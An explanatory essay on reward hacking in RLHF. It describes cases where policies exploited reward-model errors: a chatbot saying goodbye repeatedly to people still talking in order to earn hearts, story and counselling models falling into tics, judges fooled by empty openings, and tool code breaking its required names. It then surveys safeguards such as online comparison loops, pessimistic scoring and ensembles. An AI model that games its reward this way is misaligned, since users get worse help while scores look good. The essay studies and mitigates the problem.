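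*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a smaller case of a style spreading to cases where it did harm. A policy that wrote its own software tools earned more reward early in training when it split the code into helper functions. It then kept adding helper functions until no function had the name that the tool's description required. The total reward was a poor warning sign, because the same style had been associated with good code a few steps earlier.

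The creatures also spread through OpenAI's training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models produce during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning, and it found many answers mentioning goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. In terms of the threshold, this reuse raises q for the next model, so a smaller reward error is enough for the habit to take over.

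OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI does not say why the faulty reward signal favoured creatures, or whether the signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons. A simple correlation is at least as plausible a cause as rare coverage in the data. If playful answers often contain creature metaphors, a reward meant to encourage playfulness can also reward the creatures. The case shows how far training can spread a small scoring error, but it is not evidence that rarity caused the error.

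### Other habits from reward models

Several other experiments identify the style that a policy moved to, and in some of them the likely cause is clearer.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. The model was very good by ordinary standards, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores and the change in actual hearts across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn hearts. The researchers then trained policies on a mixture of rewards, giving predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The proportion of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% at a weight of 0 to 2.0% at 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.3. At the highest weight, users left 28% more hearts, but the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had not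 finished talking.

This habit came from the training data. Users tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model correctly learned that these messages get more hearts, but the error was to treat a heart as a sign of a good message. "Bye" was rare but can't have been short of examples, since at the baseline rate of 0.72%, a million training messages would include about 7,000 with the word.

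Length is an even clearer case of a habit that rarity does not explain, because long answers are plentiful in preference data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common form of reward hacking. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a policy that learned creative writing from an ordinary reward model gave answers 50% longer than those of a model that had only imitated examples. The explanations and self-praise it attached were more than three times as long.

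For other habits, the cause is harder to establish. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, which the policy then produced until training collapsed. Model judges can fail in a similar way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that collapsed into short openings with no content, which the judge accepted. Neither paper reports how common the highly scored style was in the data behind the reward.

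The most detailed record comes from Baldo and colleagues, who trained one policy to counsel patients and another to write short stories. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. In both tasks the learned reward rose throughout training, while scores on an outside benchmark rose at first and then fell. The counselling policy peaked at 3.69 on its benchmark and finished at 3.37, and the writing policy fell from 58.9 to 54.8. Language models did the grading, but the researchers found the same decline when they regraded the counselling conversations with two other models.

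By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. Nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The writing policy's private reasoning also came to mention the online forum that supplied the prompts, in 1% of cases at first and 59% at the end, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

A single reply that begins with "Okay" is fine, and OpenAI makes the same point about a single mention of a goblin. A reward model that scores answers one at a time could correctly give each of them a high score and still produce a policy that people don't want to talk to. Part of the decline may therefore come from repetition rather than wrong scores. Baldo and colleagues tested whether it helps to give the reward model the policy's earlier replies in the same conversation, where the repetition is visible.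 The benchmark score still fell as the learned reward rose.

They did not count how often these habits occurred in the preference data, so rarity is a possible but untested cause. They did test what happens when a developer corrects the errors that a policy has exploited. They added about 15,000 comparisons to the original 30,000 for counselling, each pairing a reply free of the known habits with one that had at least one of them, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old model. A policy trained on the new scores rose and then declined on the benchmark as before, but most of the habits it picked up were different. Selection would produce this result if the new comparisons had removed the largest errors and left the next largest in place.

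## New comparisons and cautious scoring as safeguards

Baldo and colleagues corrected the habits of one counselling policy, but the next policy picked up different ones. Two broader safeguards don't require a developer to know the bad habits in advance. The developer can keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers, and can lower the scores of answers that the data hardly cover. How much a developer needs either safeguard depends on how far the policy's answers have moved from the data.

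### Coverage coefficients

A coverage coefficient measures how much larger a reward model's average error can be on the policy's answers than on the data. The simplest version uses only probabilities:

ratio coefficient = largest value of π(y) / μ(y) over all answers y

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and μ(y) is the probability of y in the data distribution. If no answer is more than C times as probable under the policy as in the data, the average error can grow by a factor of at most C. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, also describe a version restricted to a class of reward functions:

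restricted coefficient = largest value, over reward functions in the class, of (average squared error on the policy's answers) / (average squared error on the data)

In an example with only two styles, 99.97% of the answers in the data are in formal English and 0.03% are in a dialect. The policy writes 87% of its answers in the dialect, as it would after the takeover described earlier. The ratio coefficient is 0.87/0.0003 = 2,900, so an average squared error of 0.0001 on the data allows an average squared error of up to 0.29 on the policy's answers.

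Suppose the reward model can only compute scores of the form 0.5 + w × content, where the correct w is 1. If it learns w = 0.9, its squared error is 0.01 on every answer in both styles. Any other wrong w also gives equal errors in the two styles, so the restricted coefficient is 1. It would still be 1 if the data contained no dialect, in which case the ratio coefficient would be infinite.

A single extra feature can undo this. If the model can also give the dialect a separate weight, it can be right about the content and wrong only about the dialect, and the restricted coefficient returns to 2,900. For linear reward functions, Jiang and Xie require the data to cover every combination of features that the policy's answers use.

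Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated both situations in *The Importance of Online Data*. In the first, 100 answers had 16 features each, and 10,000 comparisons covered only 50 of them. The best answer was not among those 50, yet reinforcement learning and DPO both made it more probable. In the second, 500 answers shared no features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no evidence about their quality.

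### How large the ratio is in practice

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early Anthropic training run in which the average ratio between the policy's probabilities and the starting model's exceeded e^25, or about 72 billion. The researchers also measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models of different sizes. They concluded that a developer is unlikely to learn the best policy from a fixed dataset.

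Other experiments report KL divergences. A KL divergence here is an average of the log-ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before, so the largest ratio must be at least e^KL. Song and colleagues measured divergences of 45 and 69 for two summarisation models trained with DPO. In 2025, Xu and colleagues measured 9.2 for a policy trained with a KL penalty and 192.6 for one trained without it. Even a divergence of 9.2 means that some answer became at least about 10,000 times as probable as before.

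However, these ratios compare exact strings, and a string can become billions of times more probable even if its style does not. A style with a share of 0.0003 can grow at most 3,333-fold, because no share can exceed 1. The huge ratios rule out any useful guarantee that depends on covering every string, but they don't show that a reward model fails on the policy's answers, which may share most of their features with the data.

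### Comparing the policy's own answers

The first safeguard is a loop. In each round, the developer

1. draws answers from the current policy
2. asks annotators to compare them
3. retrains the reward model on the old and new comparisons
4. trains a policy on the new scores.

Suppose the reward model overrates the double-dose advice in a style that made up about three in 10,000 answers in the original data, and the policy now uses that style in 87% of its answers. About 8,700 of the next 10,000 answers will then be in that style. Annotators will reject the advice, and its score will fall.

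How the developer pairs the answers also matters. If both answers come from the policy, 76% of the pairs have the overrated style on both sides and can't show that the whole style scores too high. If the style reaches 99.7% of answers, only 0.6% of the pairs compare it with another style. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* by drawing one answer from the policy and the other from the starting model. With that method, nearly every pair compares the overrated style with another one.

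The loop is much worse at finding underrated styles. If the reward model scores a good style too low by 1, training with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 can cut the style's odds by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. A style with a share of 0.0003 then falls to about 14 answers in a billion. A sample of 10,000 answers from the policy will almost certainly contain none, so annotators get no chance to correct the score. The same number of answers from the starting model would include about three, and a developer could add more by asking for deliberately varied answers.

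Ye and colleagues proposed using a second policy to find answers whose comparison with the main policy's answers is most uncertain. Finding such a policy is impractical for a large neural network, so their experiments instead used the best of four answers from the main policy, which will not include a style that the main policy has abandoned.

Even so, after three rounds of the loop, the policy won 78% of its comparisons with a policy trained on a fixed dataset. The preference model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the labels, but the policy also did better when GPT-4 was the judge. On a separate set of prompts, it beat GPT-4's own answers 17.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for the policy trained on fixed data.

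*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the loop with a reward model in place of human annotators. Over-optimisation did less harm each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each policy from the base model was the most robust choice. Baldo and colleagues saw no such improvement after their one round of corrections, possibly because a neural network can imitate another network's preferences more easily than those of clinical psychologists.

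### How many labels the loop saves

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why several rounds can be better than one large batch. Each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers cover the best policy's answers better, and the same number of labels leaves a smaller error. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the numbers of labels are

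answers from the starting model only: C / ε²

answers from the current policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C × ln(R/ε)

C is a restricted coverage coefficient, ε is the acceptable error in the policy's parameters, and R limits how far the best parameters can be from the starting ones. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives a million labels and the second about 39,000.

C appears in both formulas because the first batch has to come from the starting model. If C were e^25, even the loop would need about 280 billion labels. Kim and colleagues avoid this by drawing half of the answers from a distribution designed to cover all the features. This takes about d × R²/ε² labels for d features, whatever the value of C. With 100 features, that is 250,000 labels.

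The proofs assume that a known set of features describes the best policy and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the annotators are biased, the policy converges on their biased preferences.

### Fresh answers without new labels

Song and colleagues studied a weaker use of the policy's answers, which leaves them unlabeled. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed dataset, but the policy generates new answers during training, and the KL penalty applies to those. DPO uses only the answers in the dataset.

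Suppose there are three possible answers. The dataset contains only the first two, and the starting model never gives the third. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the first two, so a policy that gives the three answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same loss as one with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. With RLHF, the second policy would incur an infinite KL penalty.

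This difference leads to two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* means that no policy can make any answer more than C times as probable as the starting model does. A policy can put all its probability on one answer, so the starting model must give every answer a probability of at least 1/C. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this extremely hard to achieve, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. *Local coverage* applies this limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model.

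Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail completely without global coverage, even if its implied rewards are accurate on average over the data. They also prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF, assuming that the data come from the starting model and that the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′. This limit on the rewards keeps the KL divergence at or below 2R′/β. The policy's shortfall is then at most proportional to C times the square root of the reward model's average squared error.

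The takeover by a rare style can still happen under this guarantee. That example used a KL penalty and bounded rewards, but C was at least 2,900, so a tiny average error could still do great damage. Song and colleagues acknowledge that C can be exponentially large even when the KL divergence is limited.

In another test of the idea, DPO with an added KL penalty on fresh answers raised the win rate of the larger of two summarisation models from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. Full RLHF still did better, so the theory may not explain all of its advantage.

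Later work has challenged parts of this account. Song and colleagues conjectured that RLHF would need more than coverage of the best policy, but Wu, Yang and colleagues proved that this coverage is enough when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Such rewards keep the ratio of any candidate policy's probabilities to the starting model's below e^(1/β), so the starting model covers every candidate to some degree. But this limit is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and e^100 at β = 0.01. It is also a factor in their error bound for learning from new comparisons, so the bound is very weak when the KL penalty is small.

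Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, object that the proof of DPO's failure relies on events whose probability approaches zero. They construct a reasonably likely failure, in which the data cover the best of three answers well but a bad answer appears in only one comparison and wins it by luck. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose true reward is 1 lower still wins 27% of the time. In their example, DPO and several related methods have at least a 9.9% chance of losing more than 0.15 of true reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the divergence from the starting model doesn't prevent this.

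### Scoring by a lower bound

The second safeguard, pessimism, makes a lucky win count for less. Instead of the learned reward itself, the developer uses a value that the true reward probably exceeds:

cautious score = learned reward − 2 × standard error

Suppose there are three answers to the dose question. The third gives the correct advice with a useful explanation, so it deserves the highest score.

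| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Standard error | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common style | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, rare style | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Correct with explanation, rare style | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | −1.0 |

By the earlier rule of thumb, these standard errors correspond to about 400 comparisons for the common style and two for each rare style. The learned reward ranks the wrong advice first. The cautious score ranks the common correct answer first, but it ranks the best answer last. Every cautious score in the table is below the true reward, so the common correct answer has a true reward of at least 1.2.

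*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares the coverage needed for cautious scoring (pessimism) and for choosing by the learned reward. For a policy that always gives the same answer, the coverage coefficient is 1 divided by that answer's share. Cautious scoring needs coverage of only the best answer, so if that answer has a share of 0.04, the coefficient is 25. Choosing by the learned reward also requires coverage of every answer that some reward function in the class would rank first. If one of these has a share of 0.00004, the coefficient is 25,000. The paper adds that cautious scoring is harder to implement, and that standard errors are hard to calculate in a large network.

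### Training a pessimistic reward model

Xu and colleagues train the reward model to be cautious without calculating standard errors. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + λ × loss on the preference data

At each step, PET takes the best-of-n answer under the current reward model and lowers its score relative to an answer from a reference policy. The second term keeps the model consistent with the recorded comparisons. If the double-dose advice in a rare style keeps ranking first, its score keeps falling, because hardly any comparisons support a high score. The score of common correct advice falls less, because lowering it would worsen the model's predictions on many comparisons.

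Xu and colleagues tested PET with one-billion-parameter models on a summarization task. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Use of the scores | Ordinary reward model | Pessimistic reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

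Without a KL penalty, pessimism prevented a collapse. The resulting policy wrote good summaries despite a KL divergence of 114 from the reference policy, so a large distance from the starting model is not harmful in itself. It was only 0.6 percentage points ahead of the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. PET had a clearer advantage in a task that required positive film reviews, where it scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0. None of these tests measured scores on rare styles.

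The method guarantees that the policy does about as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, provided that the reward model can represent the true reward. The error bound grows with the square of the coverage coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. When the coefficient is large, a tenfold increase in it therefore requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

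### Ensembles

A developer can also estimate uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models trained with different random seeds. The answer's final score is then the lowest score from any model, or the average minus a multiple of the spread. If five models score the incorrect answer in dialect at 3.0, 2.8, 2.5, 0.1 and −0.4, using the lowest score ranks it below the correct formal advice, which scores 1.5.

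*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) simulated the annotators with a much larger "gold" reward model, so researchers could check the true reward of any answer. Eisenstein and colleagues, who also worked with human preferences, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

An ensemble can fail when the same comparisons are missing from all its models' training data. If the data never compare dialect answers with formal ones, all five models have to score one style relative to the other without direct evidence. Models built on the same base network may then all score the wrong dialect answer at about 3, so even the lowest score is too high.

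Suppose each model's error on a rare style has a standard deviation of σ, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The spread between the models is only about 0.32σ, but the error of their average is about 0.96σ. A developer who used the spread as the standard error would underestimate the uncertainty by a factor of three. Adding models barely reduces the error, because averaging does not remove the part they share.

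Reward models in an ensemble should share fewer errors if they come from different pretraining runs, since such models often disagreed in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. But different base models have often learned from much the same web text, and all the reward models in an ensemble learn from the same annotators' habits.

### What caution costs good rare styles

All these forms of caution protect against overrated rare styles by lowering the scores of rare styles in general. PET lowers the score of any high-scoring answer that the comparisons don't support, whether its advice is good or bad. The summarisation results also suggest that a developer can be too cautious, since adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%.

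Cautious scoring can also make rare styles rarer in the next dataset. Suppose a good style makes up 1% of the starting model's answers, and its cautious score is 0.4 lower than those of equally good common styles. With β = 0.1, training reduces its share to about 0.02%. If the developer draws the next 10,000 answers from the trained model, annotators will see about two in that style instead of 100. The standard error of the style's estimated reward will hardly shrink, so its cautious score will stay low.

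Good answers can also lose comparisons by chance. Rashidinejad and Tian give an example in which the starting model is already the best possible one, but a good answer loses its only comparison, and several common methods then make the model worse. Ordinary pessimism doesn't solve this, because it guarantees only that the policy does about as well as the best policy the data cover. Their method combines caution with labels that change during training, which gradually reduces the influence of comparisons judged untrustworthy. It improved on DPO by up to 13 percentage points on a chat benchmark, but they did not test how it affects good answers in rare styles.

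How to treat uncertainty depends on whether new labels are available. Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism when the dataset is fixed and exploration when a developer can collect more comparisons. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) likewise describes its methods for the two settings as tackling over-optimisation in "seemingly opposite ways".

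A developer can combine new comparisons with cautious scoring by training the released chatbot on cautious scores and choosing answers for annotators by a different rule. The chatbot would avoid an unfamiliar style until enough people had judged it, while annotators would see that style more often than users do.

### Covering styles one by one

By the rule of thumb for linked groups, estimating one style's score offset with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 comparisons with other styles. If comparisons for one style don't help estimate another's offset, the developer needs about 100,000 comparisons to cover 1,000 styles for the dose question alone. This assumes the developer can request answers in each style. If pairs are drawn at random instead, it would take about 1.25 million pairs to get 100 comparisons for a style with a 0.00004 share of answers.

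The developer needs far fewer comparisons if scores generalise. At 100 comparisons per offset, estimating a separate offset for each of the 3,125 style profiles in *RMGAP* would take about 312,500 comparisons. If each of the five traits, such as formality, shifts the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the other traits, there are only 20 offsets to estimate, because each trait has four levels besides a baseline. That would take about 2,000 comparisons. If the offsets also hold for other questions, the developer doesn't have to estimate them again for each one.

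The saving disappears if the traits interact, or if the network fails to recognise the advice in some styles. A developer can check for this by leaving ten unusual styles out of training and collecting 100 comparisons in each. Those 1,000 labels would show whether the network scores these ten styles accurately, but it could still score other styles wrongly.
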